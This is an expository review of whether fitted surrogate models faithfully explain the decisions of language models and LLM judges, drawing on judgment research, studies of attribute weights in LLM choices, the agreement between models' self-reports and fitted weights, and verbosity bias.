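x₁x₂ = (3x₁ + 3x₂ − 9) + (x₁ − 3)(x₂ − 3)

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the best-fitting additive model. Its variance is 9 × 2 + 9 × 2 = 36. The remainder has a variance of 2 × 2 = 4 and is uncorrelated with the additive part, so the total variance is 40. The additive model therefore has an R² of 36/40, or 0.90, although the rule contains no addition.

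The additive model still misstates how the features work together. It predicts that raising x₂ from 1 to 5 always adds 12 points, but the increase is 4 points when x₁ is 1 and 20 when x₁ is 5. If a researcher records only labels, even this discrepancy can disappear. Suppose the model removes every post with a product of at least 10. A surrogate that removes every post with a sum of at least 7 makes the same decision for all 25 combinations of the two features. The two rules differ only outside the original range. With values of 1 and 8, the model keeps the post because the product is 8, but the surrogate removes it because the sum is 9.

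Dawes discusses an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people estimated the value of ellipses. The experimenters had calculated each value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were the ellipse's size, eccentricity and grayness. An equally weighted sum of the three features correlated with the true values at 0.97. Dawes concluded that linear models are very useful in practice but are "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit the data too easily.

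Comparing the fit of rival models does not reliably show which rule produced the judgments. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, made up error-free data that followed a multiplicative rule. A linear model correlated with them at 0.930, while the multiplicative model, fitted in the usual way, reached only 0.899. With purely additive data, the multiplicative model reached 0.998 and the linear one 0.933. The wrong model fit better both times because the numbers the researcher assigned to the cues were not on the scale the rule used. Birnbaum recommends testing for interactions instead, by plotting the judgments against one cue separately for each level of the other. Parallel curves indicate addition, while straight lines that meet at a single point indicate multiplication.

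Defenders of surrogates can adopt this test. In the multiplication example, a researcher who adds x₁x₂ to the surrogate as a third feature will see R² rise from 0.90 to 1, so researchers can correct the surrogate's mistake by measuring how well it predicts. This requires scores or log-odds, because if the surrogate already matches every label, adding a feature can't improve the match. Defenders can also point out that the additive surrogate correctly shows that both features count toward removal, and that they count equally. It is misleading mainly for unusual combinations, such as a mild insult to a very prominent person, which it scores at 9 instead of 5.

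### Equally good surrogates with different features

So far the surrogate has used the right features, but it could match the model's decisions without them. Breiman (2001), a statistician, used the name "Rashomon" for the existence of many good models for the same data. *Two Cultures*, a set of lecture slides, repeats his example of choosing five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and Breiman presents three whose equations have errors within 1% of each other. A researcher who found only one of these equations would report its five variables as the important ones.

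If many models fit the data, a developer can probably find a readable one to use, which supports Rudin's remedy. But this variety also counts against surrogates, because the one a researcher happens to find may match a model's decisions while containing the wrong features. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes this problem for explanations in general, where near-optimal models can make similar predictions while giving the features different importance.

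Suppose again that a language model removes 100 of 1,000 posts. One surrogate removes posts that contain a threat. Another removes posts from accounts less than a day old, which works because most threats on this forum come from new accounts. If each surrogate removes 80 of those 100 posts and 20 of the other 900, each agrees with the model on 96% of posts, with a kappa of 0.78. But if the model sees only the text of a post, it cannot be basing its decisions on the age of the account.

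In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove that a surrogate can match a model on every input and still leave out features that users would object to, such as race. This can happen when the remaining features contain enough information to reconstruct the missing one. Lakkaraju and Bastani then exploited this possibility in a user study of bail decisions.

Researchers can easily solve part of the problem by excluding features that the model never received. They can also examine all the good surrogates instead of one. Rudin reports that algorithms can now find every accurate sparse decision tree for some data sets, and a feature that appears in all of them is a safer finding than one that appears in a single tree. Still, if nobody recorded the feature that the model uses, all the trees may contain the same stand-in. Researchers can also write inputs for which the competing features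 predict different decisions, such as threats from old accounts, which would lower the fidelity of at least one surrogate.

Multiplicity may also be less of a problem for surrogates of language models than for surrogates of human judges. Rudin attributes the Rashomon effect to noise, and language models' decisions often contain less noise than human judges' decisions do. However, anything that affects a decision but is missing from the surrogate's features acts like noise, and a short list of features misses much of what a text contains.

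Defenders also reply that the choice between two surrogates makes no difference to prediction as long as they never disagree. That is true, but it does not help a regulator who has to know whether a model uses race or only something that correlates with it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. High fidelity, which means matching the model's decisions, is therefore not enough to make an explanation faithful. A text generator trained on human-written explanations may produce very plausible reasons, but there is no guarantee that they are the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes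 the reasons given for it.

An explanation can even improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and so make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a surrogate formula with large weights for clarity and correctness is plausible because it resembles the reasoning of a careful judge, whether or not the LLM judge relies on those attributes.

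Fidelity is a better test than plausibility because it does not depend on anyone's impressions. Jacovi and Goldberg include it among the existing tests of faithfulness, but they show that these tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It is reasonable to infer that a surrogate that decides differently from the model also reasons differently, so low fidelity can refute a surrogate as an account of the model's reasoning. High fidelity cannot confirm the account, because different processes can produce the same decisions, as in the multiplication example, where adding and multiplying led to the same 25 decisions.

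Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside neural networks, want an explanation to describe those computations directly. In the multiplication example, they would look for the internal states that represent the two features and the step that combines them. They could then alter one of these states and check whether the output changes as multiplication predicts. Breiman, whom Rudin quotes, divided statisticians by a similar question: "are you modeling the inside of the box or not?" He was referring to the natural process that generates the data, but if the box is the network, a surrogate fitted only to outputs does not model its inside.

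Those who think surrogates do explain decisions can reply with Schwitzgebel's account of belief, in which a belief is nothing more than a pattern of behavior, so a surrogate that reproduces the pattern leaves nothing out. But that account requires the pattern to hold across a wide range of cases, and the additive and multiplicative rules describe the decisions equally well only when both features are between 1 and 5.

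Another reply is that an account of a network's internals must simplify too, since nobody can take in billions of parameters. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every interpretation is an approximation and loses information, so a strictly faithful one will probably never exist. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs, and asking whether it is enough for practical use. By this standard, being approximate does not disqualify a surrogate. But faithfulness here means how well the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, so a surrogate that agrees with the model 99% of the time but uses the wrong features would still do badly.

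## The view that a surrogate explains within a stated purpose and range

Some researchers take the middle position that a surrogate can explain a model's decisions without copying its reasoning, but only for a particular question and range of inputs, which its presenter must state. On this view, the additive surrogate from the multiplication example is a good account of which posts the model removes, if its users know the range it covers, but a bad account of how the two features combine.

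### Hoffman's paramorphic representation

The position goes back to *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960), which took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. A chemist can correctly identify a crystal as calcium carbonate without determining whether it is calcite or aragonite, which have the same chemical formula but different structures. A mineralogist can tell which it is by measuring its hardness and optical properties. Hoffman thought of a regression on a clinician's ratings in the same way as the chemist's description, as a formula that accounts for the ratings but leaves open what process produced them.

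Hoffman illustrated the point with arithmetic. Suppose the formula X + Y predicts a judge's ratings from two positive scores. The formula √(X² + 2XY + Y²) then predicts them equally well, because the two always give the same result. No set of ratings could show which calculation the judge performs, so even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. He thought a predictive formula was enough for scientific purposes and did not have to resemble anything inside the judge.

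One of Hoffman's judges, a counseling psychologist, said that he rated people's sociability by looking for patterns in their test scores, and that some scores mattered only in pairs. Hoffman built a model from this description, including products of scores, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.88. The predictions of a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) later reanalyzed clinicians' judgments collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl, and found that models that included how widely each patient's scores were scattered fit better than the linear model. The weighted sum was a useful but incomplete description, as Hoffman's term implies.

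### Surrogates as idealized models

Scientists often use models they know to be false. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. To trust such an approximation, a person must know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where nobody has checked. Mittelstadt and colleagues think experts can meet this condition but doubt that most people affected by a model's decisions can.

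Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, draws a more favorable conclusion from the same comparison. He responds to the objection that surrogates only rationalize a model's decisions, because they compute something different from the model and match it imperfectly. He accepts both premises but denies that they rule out significant understanding. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules did not interact, although they do. A student who learns the law still understands something new about how gases behave.

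Fleisher holds that people understand why something happened if they grasp information about the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. False assumptions can help them do so by removing distractions. For example, biologists use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbors. These assumptions set aside incidental details of real populations and make it easier to see that sharing is advantageous in the long run. Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in a similar way. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that the classifier relied on snow in the background. A developer can act on that finding even though the network does not compute LIME's linear formula.

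The comparison with physics is weaker because physicists can work out when the gas law is safe to use. They can add terms for the interactions between molecules and see these terms become negligible at low pressure and high temperature. No such derivation exists for a language model, so researchers have to find a surrogate's range by testing it. Physicists also know that molecules do interact, even though the gas law sets their interactions to zero. But a moderator who sees that LIME gave a word no weight cannot tell whether the word never matters or only matters little for posts similar to this one. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may still be rare, partly because different methods often identify different features for the same decision. His argument shows that a surrogate can explain a model, but researchers still need evidence that a particular surrogate does.

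The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents. One of her examples is a neural network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another network predicts diseases from medical records, but it seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it explains less about why patients fall ill. This difference comes from the evidence about the features each network uses, since the two are equally opaque.

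Sullivan's examples are models of the world, but a surrogate needs a similar link to the model it copies. High fidelity does not provide that link, as the surrogate that removed posts from new accounts showed. Without further evidence, a surrogate offers only what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of one way the decisions could come about. Such explanations can still be useful. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), philosophers use this notion to describe what scientists learn from highly idealized models that neither describe nor predict any actual system.

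Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, turns to surrogates themselves and proposes tests for them. The simplest requires the surrogate e and the target b to give the same output for every input:

b(x) = e(x) for all x

This test ignores which features the surrogate uses. Another test removes features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant and checks whether the target still makes the same decision:

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of the features that e treats as irrelevant

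Here X is the full set of features in the input. A researcher can also relax either test by requiring it to hold only with some minimum probability. The surrogate based on account age does fairly well on a relaxed version of the first test, since it matches 96% of decisions. It would fail the second, because the model keeps a new account's post if a researcher deletes the threat from it, although the surrogate treats the threat as irrelevant. Sullivan concluded that LIME and similar methods risk failing both tests, but she knew of no experiment that had carried out the second.

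### What a surrogate has to state

The middle position requires a description of the question that the surrogate answers, the inputs it covers, the features it leaves out and its known failures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the first requirement a mathematical form. The paper takes its name from an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate e, and measures the surrogate's average error over a set of questions:

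L(e) = E[D(q(C), S(q))]

Here q is a question drawn from the set, q(C) is the true answer for the target, S(q) is the surrogate's answer, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. For example, q might be what the model will decide about a given post, or what it would decide if the post did not mention the author's nationality. A surrogate can have a small error on the first type of question and a large error on the second.

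*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no set of questions is correct for every purpose, and that a researcher can choose one that favors a preferred explanation. It therefore asks researchers to declare their choice so that readers can judge it. If a surrogate answers every question in a set perfectly, then when some questions are removed, other surrogates may also answer all the remaining ones perfectly. Using fewer questions therefore makes it easier to build a good surrogate but harder to show that it is the only good one.

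The range of inputs can change which features seem important. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of explaining an image classifier by altering parts of a picture. Replacing the parts with gray makes pixels that were already gray appear to have no effect, while blurring the parts instead makes only fine texture appear to matter. For a moderation surrogate, the description of its range would have to name the forum, the language and the period from which the test posts came.

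Features that the surrogate leaves out are a bigger problem for language models than they were for Hoffman. He gave his judges only a fixed list of scores, so nothing else could consistently affect their ratings. A language model that reads a whole post may respond to its tone, its spelling or a quoted passage, and the surrogate may include none of these. A surrogate can also give weight to a feature that the judge did not use. In an example that Hoffman took from a textbook, one cue has no correlation with the judgments but correlates at 0.707 with a second cue that is correlated with them. The regression gives the first cue a weight of −0.566, and would do so even if the judge had never received it. The description should therefore list the features available to the model as well as those available to the surrogate.

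An agreement rate doesn't describe a surrogate's known failures in enough detail. For the earlier keyword rule, a useful description would give the 93% agreement rate and add that the rule misses 40 of every 100 posts the model removes, and that the model keeps a third of the posts the rule marks for removal.

### Forecasting and certification

Suppose a manager wants to know how many posts a model will remove next month so that she can hire enough people to handle appeals. The surrogate based on account age is good enough for this because it wrongly removes as many posts as it misses, so it predicts exactly the right total. She can use it even though the model never sees the age of an account, as long as next month's posts resemble the ones used for testing. If people with old accounts start making threats, the forecast will be too low, but she can discover this by comparing the surrogate's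 predictions with the model's new decisions.

A regulator who wants to certify that a model does not use a forbidden feature needs different evidence. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 posts mention that the author is an immigrant, and the model removes 60 of those 300 for that reason alone. A surrogate that does not use immigration status but matches every other decision agrees with the model on 9,940 posts, or 99.4%. That is excellent for forecasting, but the surrogate does not reveal that the model removes a fifth of the immigrants' posts for a forbidden reason.

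Adding immigration status to the surrogate would help, but a feature can receive weight without affecting the decisions, as in Hoffman's example. The regulator therefore has to test the model itself, for instance by deleting only the mention of immigration and checking whether the decision changes. Even then, if the deletion changed the decision in 1% of posts that mention immigration, a test of 300 such posts chosen at random would find no change about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A careful certificate would include the size of the effect the test could have missed.

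Mistakes also have different consequences in the two uses. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that when a model's opacity is a problem depends partly on values other than the search for truth. A bad forecast leaves an appeals team short of staff for a month, while a wrong certificate can leave discrimination in place for years. So it is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence for the certificate than for the forecast, even when both concern the same model.

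### When people forget the limits

One objection is that people will repeat the explanation without its limits. They could easily shorten "This rule predicted most removals on one forum in March" to "the model removes posts for these words". Sullivan's account of the gas law supports this objection. The law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to recognize where it is inaccurate, whereas many people who receive explanations of AI systems know little about machine learning.

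Experts can overlook limits too. Sullivan discusses a neural network that Wang and Kosinski built in 2018 to infer sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that the network picked up on grooming and on how people pose for such pictures. They still presented its success as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation, though grooming habits cannot support that theory.

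Sullivan replies that an explanation succeeds only if its users recognize its limited scope, so a correct warning is not enough if nobody takes it in. Developers would have to run user studies to find out what people believe after reading the explanation. They could then check whether the objection holds for each audience, and might find that a surrogate is unsuitable for some.

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to give laypeople a different kind of explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For example, it might list the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labeling a website as pornographic. Developers can check this explanation by running the model, and it concerns only one case, so people have fewer limits to remember. But whether it is adequate still depends on its purpose. Sullivan points out that advice on how to reverse a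 decision may leave out race, which the applicant cannot change, even if race had the largest effect. The advice may be useful, but it will mislead an applicant who mistakes it for the reason for the decision.

The reply works better for forecasting than for certification. A forecasting team can train the few people who use the surrogate, and they will see from each month's decisions if it has stopped working. A certificate is meant for people who will not read the tests behind it, and they may never learn from the model's everyday decisions that the certificate was wrong. Someone who holds the middle position can therefore accept a surrogate as a forecasting tool but refuse to certify a model based on the surrogate alone.

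## Choices between options described by listed attributes

A surrogate is most likely to match a language model when the prompt describes each option by a short list of attributes. The researcher can use those attributes as the surrogate's features, as Hoffman did with the test scores he showed his judges, and the prompt contains little else that could affect the language model's choice.

### Four attributes at three levels

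In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni of Imperial College London had language models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. The attributes for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

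Each theme had 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing. The models saw every problem in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and which option came first, and answered each version three times. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a reasoning and a non-reasoning setting, which makes eight settings in all. For each theme and setting, Freedman and Toni fitted the surrogate

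log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, and each d is the number of levels by which A is better than B on one attribute, from −2 to 2. The constant b measures any general preference for the option shown first.

The surrogates matched 80.4% of the models' responses to the test problems. Freedman and Toni compared the surrogates with two rules that need no fitting. One weights all attributes equally and adds up the differences in level, and the other counts the attributes on which each option is better.

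| Theme | Counting rule | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 62.4% | 70.3% | 77.9% |
| Policy | 63.8% | 68.6% | 83.2% |
| Software | 63.9% | 68.7% | 80.0% |
| All | 63.4% | 69.2% | 80.4% |

The simple rules are therefore about 11 and 17 percentage points behind the surrogates. Dawes's comparisons left open how well equal weights predict the judge's decisions rather than the facts. Here, equal weights predict those decisions clearly less well than fitted weights do. Some of the difference comes from ties, which both rules break by choosing A, and that choice is right about half the time. If the attribute levels were random, the equal-weight rule would tie on about a quarter of the problems and the counting rule on 36%.

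Match rates varied widely around the average. The surrogate for GPT-5-mini with reasoning matched 89.0% of the model's policy choices, but the surrogates for Ministral with reasoning matched only about 65% of its choices in each theme.

A weighted sum can fit well even when the underlying rule is not a sum, so Freedman and Toni also tried more flexible surrogates. Separate weights for one-level and two-level differences gave 80.5%, and a lookup table with a separate estimate for each combination of differences gave 80.6%. If the models had relied heavily on interactions between attributes, the table should have done noticeably better. But the test is weak, because there were 464 possible combinations and only 400 problems for fitting, and the table used an additive model where it had few examples.

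Additive surrogates can also fit a model's scores closely. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) randomized the attributes of job candidates and fitted a weighted sum to Gemini 2.0's scores, which gave an R² of 0.90. However, an additive model also reached 0.90 in the earlier example where the true rule was multiplication.

### How repeatable the choices are

The models often gave inconsistent answers, which limits how well any surrogate could predict them. Two responses to the same problem, taken from its four versions and three repeats, favored the same option only 73.3% of the time. By the bounds given earlier for the self-agreement ceiling, the best fixed prediction for each problem would match between 73.3% and 86.7% of responses. Even if the ceiling is 86.7%, the surrogates' 80.4% is 83% of the way from chance (50%) to the ceiling.

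This comparison is rough because the 73.3% reflects both random variation between runs and the effects of changing the order. The surrogate's inputs include which option came first, so it can predict part of those effects, and its true ceiling may be above 86.7%. The 73.3% is also an average over settings that may differ a lot in consistency. Repeating identical prompts and calculating the ceiling separately for each model would give a better estimate.

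Other results also suggest that noise causes many of the misses. Freedman and Toni's surrogate predicted the most common of the twelve responses to each problem 87.0% of the time. They also tested two models on choices between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, described by six attributes. The surrogates matched 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The models' repeated responses to the same problem agreed 82.2% and 86.1% of the time, which puts the upper bounds on the surrogates' accuracy at about 91% and 93%.

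Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most a weak form of Schwitzgebel's superficial belief. The models behave as if they had priorities among the attributes, but these priorities are not fully stable when the same problem is presented differently.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity because the model it imitates ignores the attributes. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 language models choose between New York hotel rooms, using profiles of 179 real hotels with ten attributes each. Five small models picked the first-listed room 88% to 100% of the time, even after Kireyev swapped the order. The rule "pick the first room" therefore reproduces most or all of these models' choices without using price or quality.

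Kireyev fitted a logistic regression to the choices of each of the other 23 models. The size of the weights in such a regression depends partly on how consistently a model chooses, so a large price weight can mean either that price strongly affects the model's choices or that its choices are very consistent. Ratios of weights avoid this problem. These ratios imply that, at a price of $250 a night, one extra point of review score (out of ten) was worth $107 to GPT-5.4 and $500 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms that cost $247 on average, while Phi-4 Mini booked rooms that cost $393.

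Kireyev also used weights fitted to choices between two rooms to predict choices among five. Across the five language models in this test, the predictions were correct 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### The reasons models name

Freedman and Toni also asked the models to name the most important attribute for each choice. They compared each answer with the surrogate's main driver, the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice, where a contribution is weight times difference, w × d. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the contributions are 1.5 and 2, so safety is the main driver despite its smaller weight.

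The named attribute matched the main driver in 61.0% of cases. In a separate conversation, the same models scored how decisive each attribute was, and the top-scoring attribute matched the main driver about as often (61.3%).

The 61.0% match rate understates the accuracy of the models' reports in one respect. When the surrogate predicts the wrong option, its main driver is an advantage of the option the model rejected, so a model that names a reason for its actual choice cannot match it. If the models always named an advantage of the option they chose, they matched the main driver in 61.0/80.4, or 76%, of the cases that the surrogate predicted correctly. But an option can be better on at most three attributes, and is often better on only one or two, so naming one of the chosen option's advantages at random would match roughly 60% of the time if attribute levels were random.

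Many mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were similar. The named attribute differed from the main driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where these contributions were most similar, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. For this comparison, the main driver was the attribute that most favored the option the model chose. The models also rarely named an obviously irrelevant attribute. When Freedman and Toni replaced the durability of a drug with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label border, the models named the replacement in at most 0.3% of cases.

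Freedman and Toni tested whether the named attribute or the fitted driver had more influence on the choice. They either removed an attribute from both options or set it to medium for both. The named attribute and the fitted driver differed in 314 cases across three combinations of model and theme.

| Intervention | Choices changed: fitted driver | Choices changed: named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
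| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Removing one attribute and keeping everything else the same tests how that attribute affects the model's choice, so the result is better evidence for the surrogate than its held-out fidelity. The surrogate identified the more influential attribute more often than the model did. However, even without this intervention, two responses to ordinary versions of the same problem disagreed 26.7% of the time, so much of the effect of removing the named attribute may be noise.

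Models' explanations also leave out influences that they may not be expected to include, such as list order. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models recommend one of five invented hotels and give a reason. They randomized seven hotel attributes and the order of the list, and measured how much each changed the chance of a recommendation. Attributes that a model mentioned more often tended to have larger effects, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 across the models. List position accounted for 4.1% of the total effect but appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the effect across all the models.

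*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists three possible reasons, drawn from research on people, why stated and fitted weights differ. The judge may lack insight, judge inconsistently, or report on a different attribute from the one the researcher measured. The last is less of a problem when the prompt names the attributes, but the other two are hard to separate if nobody knows the true weights.

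### Models trained to have known weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by setting the weights themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing one kind of choice, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each had five weights drawn at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

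Each model made 50 new choices per character, and a logistic regression fitted to those choices gave weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The regression therefore recovers a known policy quite well, although the remaining difference could come from the models' imperfect learning or from errors in estimating five weights from 50 choices.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models had not learned these preferences, and their reports correlated with them at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people usually like can't explain the trained models' higher correlations. The trained models also could not have inferred their weights from their earlier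 choices, because those choices were not in the conversation.

Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to guess, the correlation between reported and fitted weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues put the best result for people at about 0.80.

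A model's choices and its reports are very different measurements, so the fact that they partly agree gives some support to the view that fitted weights describe something real about the model. It does not show that the model computes a weighted sum. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may not be examining themselves, because training on the choices may have separately taught them to give matching descriptions. Even at a correlation of 0.75, the reports account for only 56% of the variance in the fitted weights, so asking a model for its weights is not a substitute for fitting a surrogate.

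### Comparing a model with a court or a bank

Fitted weights also make it possible to compare a language model with an institution. In their court study, Weller and Barkett used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case into 45 yes-or-no cues, on matters such as delays and access to a lawyer, and ten language models then decided the cases. Weller and Barkett fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's, and compared the resulting lists of weights, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

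cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity between a model's cue weights and the court's is 1 if their relative weights are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. It ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Across the ten models and three versions of the prompt, similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.85, so models whose weights resembled the court's tended to reach its verdicts.

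In the credit study, no model's similarity to the bank exceeded 0.06 before the researchers described the bank's policy. The correlation with accuracy was 0.77 but fell to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. The comparison depends on how well the weights describe the institutions. The regression on the court's own decisions had an AUC of only 0.714, so the court must have relied on much that the cues or the weighted sum left out. A model could therefore match the court on the coded cues and still differ from it on everything else.

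In the credit study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated an applicant's status as a foreign worker as highly important in 56.8% of cases. In the regression, this trait's share of the total weight was 0.15 at first and 0.03 after Weller and Barkett gave the model the bank's policy. An auditor who relied on the model's stated ratings would probably overestimate how much the trait affected its decisions under that policy.

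Telling a model about the weights fitted to its decisions can make its later decisions worse. When Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast how its credit decisions differed from the bank's, including that it approved too few applicants, its approval rate rose from 37.5% to 99.5%.

### When the context changes the weights

Fitting a surrogate only to the options' attributes assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't matter. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov tested this assumption in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), using about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of the same product. They added a sentence that presented the purchase either as an indulgence, such as a small reward, or as a practical matter, such as an ordinary purchase, and kept the products and prices the same.

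All twelve models chose the premium version more often in the indulgent context, on average more than twice as often. A surrogate could capture a uniform shift with one extra feature for the context. To test whether the weights on price and quality also changed, Sun and colleagues varied each separately and fitted regressions with an interaction between context and attribute. They did this for the ten models whose log-odds they could obtain.

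A theory of human choice predicts that an indulgent context makes people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and type of context showed both changes, while 62% showed one and 12% showed the opposite of both. Every model still preferred lower prices and higher quality in both contexts. A surrogate fitted in one context would therefore get the direction of the price and quality effects right in the other, but not their size.

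Earlier items in the same prompt can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues put eight other shopping questions before the one they were testing. The share of premium choices was 49% when all eight were practical and 74% when all eight were indulgent. An experiment that asks every question in a new conversation will not detect this effect.

Sometimes the weights should change with the context. In the hotel study by Baig and colleagues, environmental certification was worth $65 a night when the prompt described a couple who cared about sustainability and $37 when it described a family on a budget. A single surrogate for both prompts would average weights that should differ.

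### What synthetic profiles leave out

Researchers who invent the profiles can easily separate the effects of attributes by varying each one independently, but the attributes of real options tend to occur together. In *PriceBench*, GPT-5.4 seemed to strongly prefer Wyndham hotels to independent hotels, with a weight of 2.17. When Kireyev added the neighborhood to the regression, the weight fell to 1.23, so part of the apparent preference for the brand was a preference for its locations.

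A model's choices can depend on more than the listed attributes. Baig and colleagues gave their hotels neutral names at random, but the names still had a small effect on the recommendations. The wording of an attribute may matter too. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), access to a hotel's club was the most important factor other than price, but the prompt described it at greater length than the other attributes, which may have inflated its weight.

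Attributes can also interact. Baig and colleagues found that a high guest rating did more to raise a hotel's chances of being chosen when the rating came from many reviews. A surrogate with separate weights for the rating and the number of reviews would miss this.

The synthetic test may be harder than real use in one respect, because Freedman and Toni excluded every pair in which one option was at least as good as the other on all attributes. Everyday choices include many such pairs, and both a model and its surrogate would usually pick the better option, so fidelity on a natural mix of choices could be higher than 80.4%.

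More importantly, a synthetic profile gives attribute levels instead of evidence. It might list a drug's safety as "high", whereas a real drug comes with trial results and reports of side effects. A language model that reads those documents has to judge how safe the drug is before it can weigh safety against efficacy, and a surrogate fitted to listed levels does not describe that judgment. When a model compares two written answers, the prompt usually contains no list of attributes, so the researcher has to decide what to measure before fitting any weights.

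## Preferences between two written answers

Length is the easiest difference to measure between two written answers. "Pick the longer answer" is a surrogate with a single feature and no weights to fit, so any more elaborate surrogate of an LLM judge should at least beat it.

### Length and style

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) credit Zheng and colleagues (2023) with the first study of this verbosity bias. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues published a version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard that corrects for length.

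Style proved hard to separate from quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) examined 12,000 judgments in which GPT-4o scored answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain why scores are correlated, placed correctness, completeness and style mainly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. A loading of 1 would mean that the score and the factor always move together. Conciseness was almost unrelated to this factor, with a loading of −0.10. A surrogate that used only GPT-4o's style scores would therefore have looked much like one that used only its correctness scores.

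More recent figures show that the length rule works better on some pairs than on others. Cao and colleagues had 21 language models indicate which of two answers was more verbose, and compared the results with the preference labels in 17 public datasets. Picking the more verbose answer matched 79% of the AI-generated labels in Nectar, but only 27% of the benchmark-derived labels in PPE Best-of-K. Across all the datasets, it matched 58.7%. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that predictors that ignore the quality being judged matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

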